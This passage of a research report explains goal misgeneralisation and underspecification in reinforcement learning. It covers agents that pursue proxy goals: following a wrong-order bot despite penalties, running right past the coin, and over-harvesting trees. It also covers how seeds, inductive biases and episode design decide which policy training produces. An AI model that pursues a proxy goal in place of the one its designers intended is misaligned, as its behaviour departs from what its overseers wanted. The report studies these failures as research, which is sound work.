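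While the agent was still unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so training could not distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered.

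### Uncertainty that training does not reward a policy for handling

Training on a limited set of levels can also teach an agent the right goal but a poor way of pursuing it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which the agent has to name the piece of clothing in a picture. The agent loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right. Standard training produced a policy that always gives the same answer to the same picture, so when its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess indefinitely.

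Suppose a new picture has a 90 per cent chance of being a T-shirt and a 10 per cent chance of being a coat, and the game stops after 20 guesses. An agent that always answers "T-shirt" makes 2 wrong guesses on average, because one time in ten it is wrong 20 times. An agent that answers "T-shirt" first and "coat" after a miss averages 0.1. If the agent has no memory of its earlier guesses, it does best by guessing at random. Ghosh and colleagues derive that it should give each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the answer is right. Here that means answering "T-shirt" three times in four, which averages about 0.6 wrong guesses.

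The agent has learned the labels of the training pictures, so it never needs a second guess there, and what it would do after a wrong guess doesn't affect its reward. In the experiment, the standard policy and two variants that changed their answer after a wrong guess performed equally well in training, but the standard policy did worst on new pictures.

The general argument concerns what the agent can observe. A problem is fully observed if the current observation contains everything needed to choose the best action, and for such problems a fixed rule without memory or randomness is enough. The guessing game qualifies, since the picture determines the label. After training on a limited set of levels, however, many environments $M$ remain consistent with the training data $D$. Ghosh and colleagues imagine drawing one of them at the start of each episode, in proportion to its plausibility,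 without revealing which. If the initial assumptions about plausibility are sound, a policy's expected return in the real environment equals its average return in this imagined problem:

$$J_{\text{hidden}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right].$$

The policy cannot observe which environment it is in, so the problem becomes partially observed. The best policy will generally use memory, and it may even choose actions that are not the best in any of the possible environments. For example, a robot zookeeper looking for the otters can read a map, which always identifies the right enclosure, or peek through windows, which works 95 per cent of the time. Training favours the map because the robot can learn to read it perfectly in every training zoo. In new zoos, peeking is better if the robot reads the maps correctly less than 95 per cent of the time.

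Adding randomness everywhere does not reliably solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus can still leave a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) describes policies that run into a wall or double back in unfamiliar mazes, then keep repeating the mistake. A good policy would move decisively in familiar mazes and try something else when a move fails.

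Tests on Procgen support the practical side of this argument. With only 50 training mazes, a standard policy's test score fell as training went on and ended below the untrained policy's. As an alternative, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of levels, penalised disagreement between them and combined the policies. With the usual 200 levels, this method beat standard training in three games and matched it in a fourth. In the maze game, combining four policies without the penalty also helped, though less, so part of the gain there came from using several policies. Four samples are also only a rough approximation of all the environments that fit the data.

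An agent can learn the wrong goal if that goal earns the same reward in training as the intended one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. During training, an expert bot often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. But the bot was never wrong in training, so "follow the bot" earned the same reward as "follow the bot unless it leads to penalties".

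That environment is unusual because nobody built it to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their other examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so those examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

### Is it really a goal?

One could object that a network that has learned to press the right arrow key and jump over obstacles has only a habit, and that calling it a goal suggests plans or desires that no experiment has shown.

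Shah and colleagues avoid this by defining goals through behaviour. A policy's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. Goal misgeneralisation then requires that the policy be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave consistently with some other goal. They count a policy as capable if a little further tuning would make it perform the task well. Friedl and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires the agent to act optimally for the wrong goal in the new setting. A CoinRun policy that sometimes dies while heading right would not meet this standard.

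Langosco and colleagues answer the objection by comparing how probable a path is under two mixtures, one of goal-seeking "agents" and one of unoptimised "devices". An agent heads for a goal with occasional random moves, and a device follows a fixed rule from observations to actions. They define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when the reward is low in the new environment and the observed paths are more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

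In the 20-by-20 grid, an agent's goal was equally likely to be any accessible square. A device could detect only the kind of square directly ahead, and every possible rule for its behavior was equally likely. Under these assumptions, the path to the goal's old square almost certainly came from an agent, and the path that got stuck probably came from a device.

The test therefore shows that one can tell competent pursuit of the wrong target from incompetence without looking inside the network. It shows less about trained networks, because the researchers scripted the paths to imitate the behaviour they had seen in the maze experiments. The result also depends on which devices the mixture contains. If simple habits such as "go up and right until blocked" had received much of the weight, a path to the upper right corner would have looked far more device-like. A high score for "agent" also does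 not show whether the network contains anything resembling a goal.

Changing the environment again can show which description of a policy's goal better predicts its behaviour. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit the original failure equally well. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by making the end wall permeable. The policy went through the wall in all 114 runs in which it reached it, as "go right" predicts.

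The same experiment makes it hard to say that the network has a single goal. The network had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy, however, ran past the place where those estimates were highest.

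## How network biases, random seeds and early experience settle the outcome

When several policies fit the training reward equally well, something other than the reward determines which one training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. They contrast it with cases in which the training data favour a shortcut, so that every retrained model should take it. Under underspecification, two models can behave differently even if their training runs differed only in random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of levels.

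But a failure that appears under every seed does not prove that the training data favoured it. In CoinRun, going right earned as much reward in training as getting the coin, yet Langosco and colleagues saw their policies go right under several seeds. Inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and learning algorithm to find some solutions before others, probably caused this. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or to provide more frequent feedback. But a follow-up to one of their maze experiments showed that it is hard to guess what counts as simple for a network.

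### Colour, shape and colour channels

In that experiment, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This suggests, but does not establish, that colour influenced the network's choice more than shape did.

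Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first found a flaw in the test. The game shrinks each image before the network receives it, and in their sample of levels this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The mouse may sometimes have chosen the gem because only the gem was visible.

They therefore built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends, pure colours and objects that never disappeared. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. Only the seed differed between agents within each experiment. Each agent faced the same 1,000 new levels for every pair of objects. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the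 time, so choosing an object in 80 per cent of levels counted as a full preference.

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. A researcher who tested only the green line, and only on an agent that chose it, would have reported a preference for shape over colour.

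Their explanation is that the network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so a network can find a yellow line in either of those channels, and training does not favor one over the other. A network that relies on the red channel cannot detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. One that relies on the green channel detects both objects equally well, and may then go to the line because its shape is familiar.

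By this reasoning, the red line should also have divided the agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that it didn't because of the decorative background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the channels. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Changing the backgrounds before training altered which preference was common, even though the reward, the maze and the line stayed the same.

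The channel explanation accounts for much of the behaviour, but not all. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line explained 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had apparently also learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one channel. They expected these agents to agree, but could not explain why about half preferred a yellow line and the rest a red gem.

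In the largest experiment, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The researchers found it by searching the results for oddities, and a search that broad was likely to find some. Still, they measured the agent's preference over 1,000 levels, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of testing. How often training produces such an agent is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90.

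### How much the seed changes

D'Amour and colleagues had already shown the same pattern in supervised learning. They trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the distorted images, so picking the seed with the best standard score would not have helped find a classifier that handled distortion well.

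They also trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models were about equally accurate, but the correlation between their gender-occupation associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The random seed can change even the training score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) compared ten runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using identical settings but different seeds. It split the runs into two groups of five, and their average learning curves differed so much that someone using a statistical test would have concluded they came from two different algorithms.

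Recent papers still find that results vary widely with the random seed. *GzDRL* (2026) used a deterministic robot simulator. The learning curves from five training runs with the same seed coincided, while those from five runs with different seeds spread widely, even though the simulator's own seed and all other settings were unchanged. *CRAX* (2026) trained agents with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With two seeds, the margin of error on the average final score was about 90 per cent of that average. It fell to 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five.

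Language models' scores usually vary less between seeds. *SD-Search* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models to answer questions with a search engine, using five seeds per method. On the larger tests, the standard deviation between seeds was about one percentage point or less. *MLToolBench* (2026) used reinforcement learning, with three seeds, to train a 35-billion-parameter model that uses tools to develop machine-learning systems. Success rates ranged from 46.8 to 48.8 per cent on familiar types of task and from 42 to 44 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The spread was about two percentage points in both cases, whereas D'Amour's image classifiers varied more on unfamiliar data.

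One reason for this stability is that all three MLToolBench runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so the seed changed only the order of tasks and the sampling of attempts. Success rates can also hide differences in behaviour, because two models that each solve 48 per cent of tasks may solve different tasks or solve them in different ways.

Measurements of behaviour other than success are less reassuring, although they come from supervised fine-tuning. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), training a small Llama model on the same ordinary instruction data gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness above the starting model's level under every seed, so the seed changed the size of the effect but not its direction. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one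 fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar usually quoted. A difference between two recipes can therefore look significant yet be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe.

Some evidence points the other way. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes and found that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studied language models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on narrow data. Ordinary changes to the learning schedule did not produce a strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss, though such a solution might exist.

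The variation is also hard to trace to one part of the seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained three sets of five language models. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Either change alone produced nearly as much variation as both together, so fixing the initial weights alone would make the final loss only slightly more predictable.

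### Strategies that are tried more often

The policy collects its own data, so a strategy it rarely tries receives fewer updates than one it tries often, even if the rare strategy is better.

A policy with two strategies shows how strong this effect is. Let $p$ be the probability of the better strategy and $\Delta$ its lead in reward. The policy stores a single number, the logit $z$, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, the logit moves at the rate

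$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

The factor $p$ makes learning slow while the better strategy is rare. Dividing by this rate and integrating gives the time needed to get from a starting probability $p_0$ to 50 per cent:

$$T = \frac{1}{\Delta}\left[\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

This is about $13/\Delta$ from $p_0 = 0.1$ and about $1{,}013/\Delta$ from $p_0 = 0.001$. Making $p_0$ a hundred times smaller therefore makes the wait 76 times longer.

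At the maze fork described earlier, with B's reward at 1.12, route B is better by about 0.005. A policy that initially takes B 10 per cent of the time reaches 50 per cent after roughly 2,500 time units of training. One that initially takes B 0.1 per cent of the time reaches 50 per cent after about 193,000. If training stops after 10,000 units, the first policy usually takes B and the second almost always takes A, although both had the same maze, reward and algorithm.

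The calculation assumes that training averages over unlimited attempts. Real training uses small batches, and a strategy with probability 0.001 has a less than 1 per cent chance of appearing in a batch of eight attempts. Neural networks also share parameters between strategies, so practising one strategy can make another more or less likely. The calculation therefore describes the feedback but cannot predict how long a real training run will take.

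When there are three actions, training can first move a policy towards the wrong one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) examined a policy that initially chose the worst action 94 per cent of the time. When the initial probability was 5 per cent for the best action and 1 per cent for the second best, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. With those two probabilities swapped, it moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to leave it.

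Each action's logit changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy initially chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward is then 0.055, and the second-best action's logit grows more than four times as fast as the best action's because the policy chooses it five times as often. Once the second-best action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9. The best action's logit then grows slowly because its reward is only slightly above average and its probability is low. Larger learning rates do not reliably help. *Small steps no more* (2025) found that they can commit a policy to one action early, after which the gradient becomes small and progress slows.

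Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, weight each update according to the action's advantage and how unlikely the action was, so rare successes count for more. They prove that, for a single choice among a fixed set of actions, an idealised version of this method removes the trap near a poor action. The proof does not cover neural networks, but a network trained with the method also recovered from bad starting points faster than one trained in the standard way. The long wait is therefore partly due to the standard algorithm, and a different algorithm could produce a different policy from the same environment.

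### When the strategies are equally good

If $\Delta = 0$, the exact gradient is zero and would leave $p$ where it started. In training, the gradient is estimated from samples, so sampling noise determines which strategy the policy comes to favor. Suppose both strategies succeed half the time. In a small batch, one may succeed more often by luck, and the update makes it more common. The next batch may reverse this, but a strategy that becomes rare appears in fewer batches and has fewer chances to recover.

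Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that GRPO can also amplify luck when some attempts fail. They analyse pass-or-fail tasks, where every correct solution receives the same advantage. The more common of two correct solutions appears more often in each batch, so it receives a larger total update. In expectation, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities grows at a rate proportional to the gap between those probabilities, so the gap tends to widen. In a small simulation with three correct answers that started equally likely, GRPO concentrated on whichever answer random sampling had favoured.

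In the model that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) present in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, GRPO instead preserves the ratios between correct solutions on average, and only the noise from finite batches makes them drift. They assume an update that raises the probability of every correct solution by the same percentage, whereas Lochab and colleagues move each solution's logit in proportion to how often the policy samples it. A real network follows neither rule exactly, so it is unclear how much of the concentration is systematic and how much is drift. In both models, if the solutions start with equal probability, chance determines which one comes to dominate.

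How evenly a policy uses the available solutions affects how well it copes when the environment changes after training. Suppose a task has four solutions and a software update disables one. Before any retraining, a policy that used all four equally still succeeds three times in four, while one that had settled on the disabled solution fails every time. Lochab and colleagues prove that spreading probability evenly over the correct solutions gives the best worst-case result when an unknown few of them stop working. They added a penalty to GRPO for using correct solutions unevenly. On one mathematics competition, this raised by up to 10 percentage points the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right, while accuracy on single attempts remained competitive.

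### Overlearning from early experience

Early experience can also damage a network's ability to learn from later experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an algorithm that stores and reuses past experience. In one condition, they collected 100 data points, updated the agent 100,000 times on them and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

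A milder, more realistic version of this training had a similar effect. An agent that made nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, performed poorly. A newly initialised agent given the same stored experience learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough, and the first agent performed poorly because of what the earlier updates had done to its network.

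They periodically reinitialised part or all of the network while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the typical score from 501 to 656. Scores did not improve on some tasks, including one that the agent already solved consistently without reinitialisation.

These experiments measured performance, so they show that early data can leave an agent less capable, but not that it can change the agent's goal. They also used algorithms that reuse old data many times. Most language-model training draws fresh attempts from the current policy, so this kind of overlearning should matter less there. The feedback loop remains, though, because the policy more often tries the strategies it already prefers and so gets more training on them. There is separate evidence that the order of tasks in training also affects the outcome.

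### Uneven return landscapes

The last few updates can matter too. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied how the return of simulated robots changes with the network's parameters. They took 600 policies from three algorithms and separately applied 1,000 single updates to each, using a different random batch of data each time. The policies and the simulator were deterministic, so any difference in return came from the single update.

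Policies with similar average returns differed greatly in how well they withstood an update. Many lost more than half their return after some updates, and the worst did so after up to roughly 10 per cent of updates. In these failures, the robot moved almost exactly as before until one misstep made it fall or get stuck, rather than getting gradually worse at walking. Two policies for a hopping robot scored about the same, but the less stable one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster, while the more stable one hopped upright.

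Rahn and colleagues also blended the parameters of pairs of policies, moving in a straight line from one to the other. Between two policies from the same run, the return almost never collapsed, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. Between policies from different runs, it often dropped very low along the way. They suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. If so, the seed and early training determine the family, and later training mostly refines it. A less direct path between the families might avoid the low returns, but they tested only straight lines.

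This kind of instability can be partly corrected. Rahn and colleagues made policies steadier by rejecting updates that led to worse neighbourhoods. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, instead penalised actions whose predicted returns included extreme outcomes. In a two-legged walking task, this reduced the spread of returns after an update by 75 per cent while keeping the average return comparable. The spread also fell in two other tasks, but rose by more than 50 per cent in HalfCheetah.

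Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, argue that in certain control problems the return varies so irregularly with the parameters that no gradient exists. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) suggests why training can work anyway. Policies usually add random noise to their actions during training, and averaging over this noise smooths out the irregularities. The smoothing can also erase the best policy if only a very small region of parameters leads to it. Exploration noise is therefore another inductive bias, favouring behaviour that still works when the actions are slightly wrong.

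### Claims about one trained model

Testing a trained policy can establish that it prefers the yellow gem, but showing that training on yellow lines produces a preference for yellow takes many training runs with different seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a model's behaviour may be true of that model but not of one retrained with another seed.

For the same reason, a researcher comparing two training mazes has to train several policies in each. Suppose policies learn the proxy goal with 10 per cent of seeds in one maze and 40 per cent in another. If the researcher trains one policy in each, both or neither will learn the proxy goal 58 per cent of the time. Another 6 per cent of the time, only the policy from the safer maze will learn it, and the researcher will draw the wrong conclusion.

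Rare outcomes are even harder to study. If one seed in 512 leads to an unusual preference, ten training runs have about a 2 per cent chance of including such a seed, and reaching a 95 per cent chance would take roughly 1,500 runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek were able to do hundreds of runs because each took less than an hour, but they consider such an experiment infeasible for the largest AI models. A developer who trains a large model once cannot tell from that run whether its behaviour is typical of the training procedure, and people will use that model even if it is atypical.

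## Sensitivity to observations, dynamics and episode rules

Changing the background textures in a maze changed which objects agents preferred, although the textures did not affect the reward. Designers make many such choices without much thought, including what appears on the screen, where objects start, how reliably actions work and when an episode ends. Researchers have varied each of these, sometimes before training and sometimes after.

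### What the policy observes

In the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, agents earn reward for moving right through a level. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels and made saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the score and timer. An agent trained on only this scoreboard reached the same training reward as agents that received the whole picture. In a familiar level, the elapsed time is a good indication of how far Sonic has got and therefore of what to do next.

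The scoreboard can mislead a policy in an unfamiliar level. When Song and colleagues covered it with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, but only about 10 per cent of the reward, perhaps because other misleading cues remained. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move left as Sonic moves right.

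Song and colleagues model the problem by dividing each observation into a part that means the same thing in every level and a part whose meaning changes between levels. Suppose the right action is a number $s$, and the agent receives two inputs that both equal $s$ in the training level. If the policy multiplies them by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results, it acts perfectly whenever the weights sum to 1. Now suppose the second input equals $-s$ in a new level, so the action becomes

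$$w_1 s - w_2 s = (w_1 - w_2)\,s.$$

In the new level, a policy with weights of 1 and 0 still acts perfectly, while one with weights of 0 and 1 does the opposite of what it should. If both weights start at zero, training increases them equally, because the two inputs are identical in the training data, and stops when each reaches one half. The two halves cancel in the new level, so the agent does nothing. Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot remove the dependence on the changeable part of the observation in a one-step control problem of this kind.

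*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) discusses Pong agents that learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball up and down and so reveals its height. Their scores drop if someone hides the opponent after training or changes how it moves, even though the ball remains in full view. Saliency maps for these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so the maps alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the agents play by following the ball.

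### Where things start

Early studies found that very small changes to the start position could ruin a trained policy. For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the Atari game Amidar, in which the player walks along a grid, avoiding five enemies, and scores the first time it covers each line segment. Every training game began from the same position.

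After training the agent, the researchers filled in one segment of the level before the game began. This left the level slightly closer to completion, but the agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten. When a few segments were filled in, or the player started in a different place, the agent mostly stood still and often covered no segments. The network overestimated future reward in these positions, so its estimates did not reveal the problem.

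The altered games were not much harder to learn. New agents earned 77 per cent of the original agent's usual reward when trained with randomly filled segments, and 90 per cent when trained with random player positions. Witty and colleagues also trained agents that took 50 random actions at the start of each game. These agents earned almost twice as much as the original agent in the altered positions.

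Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained agents on Breakout and then moved the paddle up by a few pixels. An agent that received only images averaged 0.6 points per game, and one that also received object positions averaged 11. The paper's own system, which learns rules for how objects move and plans with them, averaged 41. The paper does not report what the first two agents scored in the original game, so the results do not establish that their performance collapsed, though they are often read that way. These agents were also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what is now usual for Atari, and may have been weak players even before the paddle was moved.

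A lower score may also mean that the altered game is harder. Blüml and colleagues dealt with this by making games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Space Invaders, they moved the player's shields sideways by one to three pixels. They also asked people to practise a game for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for 15 more and then play an altered version for 15. People's average scores rose in 13 of 15 games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

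The agents' scores mostly fell. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms in the study, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Across a larger set of variations, its average score still exceeded that of expert human players because it had outscored them by so much in the original games. Its apparent fragility therefore depends on whether it is compared with people or with its own earlier score.

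People know before they play that a stationary car is harmless, whereas the agents had learned only from one version of one game. This makes the comparison unfair as a contest between learners, but it still shows that a high score is poor evidence that a policy has learned what a person would learn from the same game. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels coped well with changes of colour but still did much worse under most changes to the gameplay, so poor vision does not fully explain the failures.

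Blüml and colleagues describe these policies as misaligned, but a fall in score could reflect either goal misgeneralisation or a capability failure, as this report uses those terms. The Pong agent that can no longer return the ball is incompetent in the new game, and its score is no reason to think it is pursuing a different goal.

### How actions take effect

Atari games normally respond identically to the same sequence of actions. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, showed how much an agent can gain from this with the Brute, a program that remembers the sequences it has tried and replays the best one. The Brute averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix, while DQN, a standard deep-learning agent that responds to the screen, averaged 3,501.

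The researchers then introduced "sticky actions": on every step, the game had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They retrained both agents under this rule. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

With sticky actions, a new action takes effect on time with probability 0.75, so a memorised sequence that switches action 20 times has a $0.75^{20}$ chance, or about 0.3 per cent, of playing back exactly as planned. Memorising a sequence is therefore no longer a good strategy, although the rewards and the rest of the game are the same. For agents that respond to the screen, *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lower scores a little, but sometimes raise them.

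Sticky actions remove only one kind of shortcut. Blüml and colleagues trained their agents with the same 25 per cent rule, and the agents still failed in the simplified games.

In the noise experiments by Bono and colleagues, described earlier, agents sometimes did better when trained without the noise they would face later. To create the noise, they calculated the probability of every possible next state in each game, added a random number to each probability and rescaled the results to sum to 1. A ghost in PacMan could then occasionally jump to a square it could not normally reach.

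This is surprising because the agent trained without noise learns the wrong probabilities for the environment it is tested in. Yet it performed better in averages over 500 agents, with two learning algorithms and two exploration methods. Training in a simpler game also helped when the change was easier to interpret, such as ghosts that sometimes teleported. Most of these agents stored their estimates in tables, but the researchers found the same pattern in PacMan with DQN.

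Bono and colleagues compare this to learning tennis indoors, where a beginner can master the basics without wind. They found that when noise-free training did better, agents trained with and without noise had explored much the same actions in the same states. When it did worse, each kind of agent had tried many state-action combinations that the other had not. This pattern helps predict when noise-free training is safe, but it does not fully explain why it should be better.

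A plausible reason is that noise makes the agents' estimates less accurate. The agents kept an estimated value for each action and moved it 5 per cent of the way towards each new result. If results vary with a standard deviation of 100 points, the estimate keeps fluctuating by about 16 points, however long training lasts. That is comparable to the reward for eating a food pellet, so the agent may often rank two actions wrongly. An agent trained without the extra noise has steadier estimates, and its policy may still be close to the best one when the noise is mild.

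This also helps reconcile the result with the Brute's failure. In a fully predictable game, adding randomness before training makes memorisation ineffective and so favours policies that respond to events. The ghosts in Bono and colleagues' PacMan already moved at random, so there was little memorisation left to discourage, and the added randomness mainly hurt the agents by making their learning noisier.

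### When the episode ends

Time limits and per-step penalties can change which behaviour is optimal even if the goals and their rewards stay the same. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner, a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner and a penalty of 1 point per move. Suppose an agent in a similar grid starts two moves from the 20-point goal and six from the 50-point goal. It can stay put without penalty, and rewards are not discounted.

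| Time limit | Cost per move | Return from small goal | Return from large goal | Return from staying put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18 | 44 | 0 | Large goal |
| 3 steps | 1 | 18 | −3 | 0 | Small goal |
| None | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Small goal |
| None | 11 | −2 | −16 | 0 | Stay put |

With a limit of three steps, the agent cannot reach the large goal, and moving toward it only incurs penalties. Without a limit, the best choice switches from the large goal to the small one at a penalty of 7.5 per move, as abruptly as the choice of route at the maze fork. Above a penalty of 10 per move, the total penalty for reaching either goal exceeds its reward.

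How the learning algorithm treats the time limit also matters. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents in their grid with the same three-step episodes. The standard agent could not observe the time remaining, and its algorithm treated running out of time like any other ending. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there. An agent that could observe the remaining time went to the nearest goal when it could reach it and otherwise stayed put. For the third agent, the algorithm treated the time limit as an interruption and added the estimated value of what would have come next. This agent headed for the goal with the higher reward.

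Which of the last two policies is right depends on the intended task. Some tasks end after a fixed time, while in others the designer only wants to restart the agent often so that it experiences varied situations.

The difference is clear in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. An agent trained with a 300-step limit, which could observe the remaining time, learned to throw itself forward just before the end and would fall if the episode continued. Another agent, trained on episodes of only 200 steps with the limit treated as an interruption, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

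Short episodes were enough there because hopping looks much the same after 10,000 steps as after 100. In the game of apples and shields described earlier, short episodes did not give the agent the experience it needed of a board without monsters, and handling the time limit differently would not have changed that.

### Design choices in simulated walking

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied design choices for simulated walking robots and trained ten policies for each setting. Their clearest example is a bonus for each timestep the robot stays upright. With no bonus, a two-legged robot learned to fall forward. With a bonus of 1 it learned to walk, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced in place and never took a step.

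A rough calculation shows how a larger bonus can discourage walking. Suppose walking earns 1 point per step on top of the bonus, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and a novice walker has a 0.05 per cent chance of falling on each step. This walker collects rewards for 787 steps on average.

- With a bonus of 1, walking earns about 1,574 points and standing still earns 1,000.
- With a bonus of 5, walking earns about 4,722 points and standing still earns 5,000.

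With the larger bonus, a robot that walked without ever falling would earn 6,000 points. Standing still is therefore better only for a robot that walks poorly, as every robot does early in training. If it settles on standing still, it gets little of the practice it needs to earn more points by walking.

Robots normally start each episode in almost the same pose, which makes learning faster. Reda and colleagues also tested policies trained this way from more varied poses and compared them with policies trained on those poses. When the two-legged robot's joints could start anywhere within half their range, the policy trained on the usual pose scored 199, against about 1,790 for the policy trained on varied poses. For HalfCheetah, which cannot end an episode by falling, the policy trained on the usual pose scored slightly higher than the one trained on varied poses, even when the joints could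 start anywhere in their full range. Reda and colleagues suggest that such stable robots soon settle into similar positions wherever they start.

The effect of control frequency, meaning how often the policy chooses a new action, differed between robots. The two-legged walker and the one-legged hopper learned best when choosing a new action every simulation step. A four-legged robot did best holding each action for two steps, and a humanoid for three or four. HalfCheetah was not very sensitive to the setting. Holding actions for longer also meant fewer learning updates per simulated step, so these differences may not come from control frequency alone.

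Most of these changes came before training and affected how well the robots learned to move. They are evidence about competence but, apart from the upright bonus, provide little evidence about which goal a policy will pursue.

### Larger and pretrained agents

Most of the agents discussed so far were small networks trained only on a single game or simulator. One might expect larger networks with broader training to be less sensitive to such changes.

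Song and colleagues trained a range of image-recognition networks on 100 levels of CoinRun and found that size alone did not prevent overfitting. Nearly all the networks earned the full 10 points in training, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. A network with 152 layers scored no better than a similar one with 50. Larger networks did overfit less in some of their other experiments, so size can help, but these networks had no broader training.

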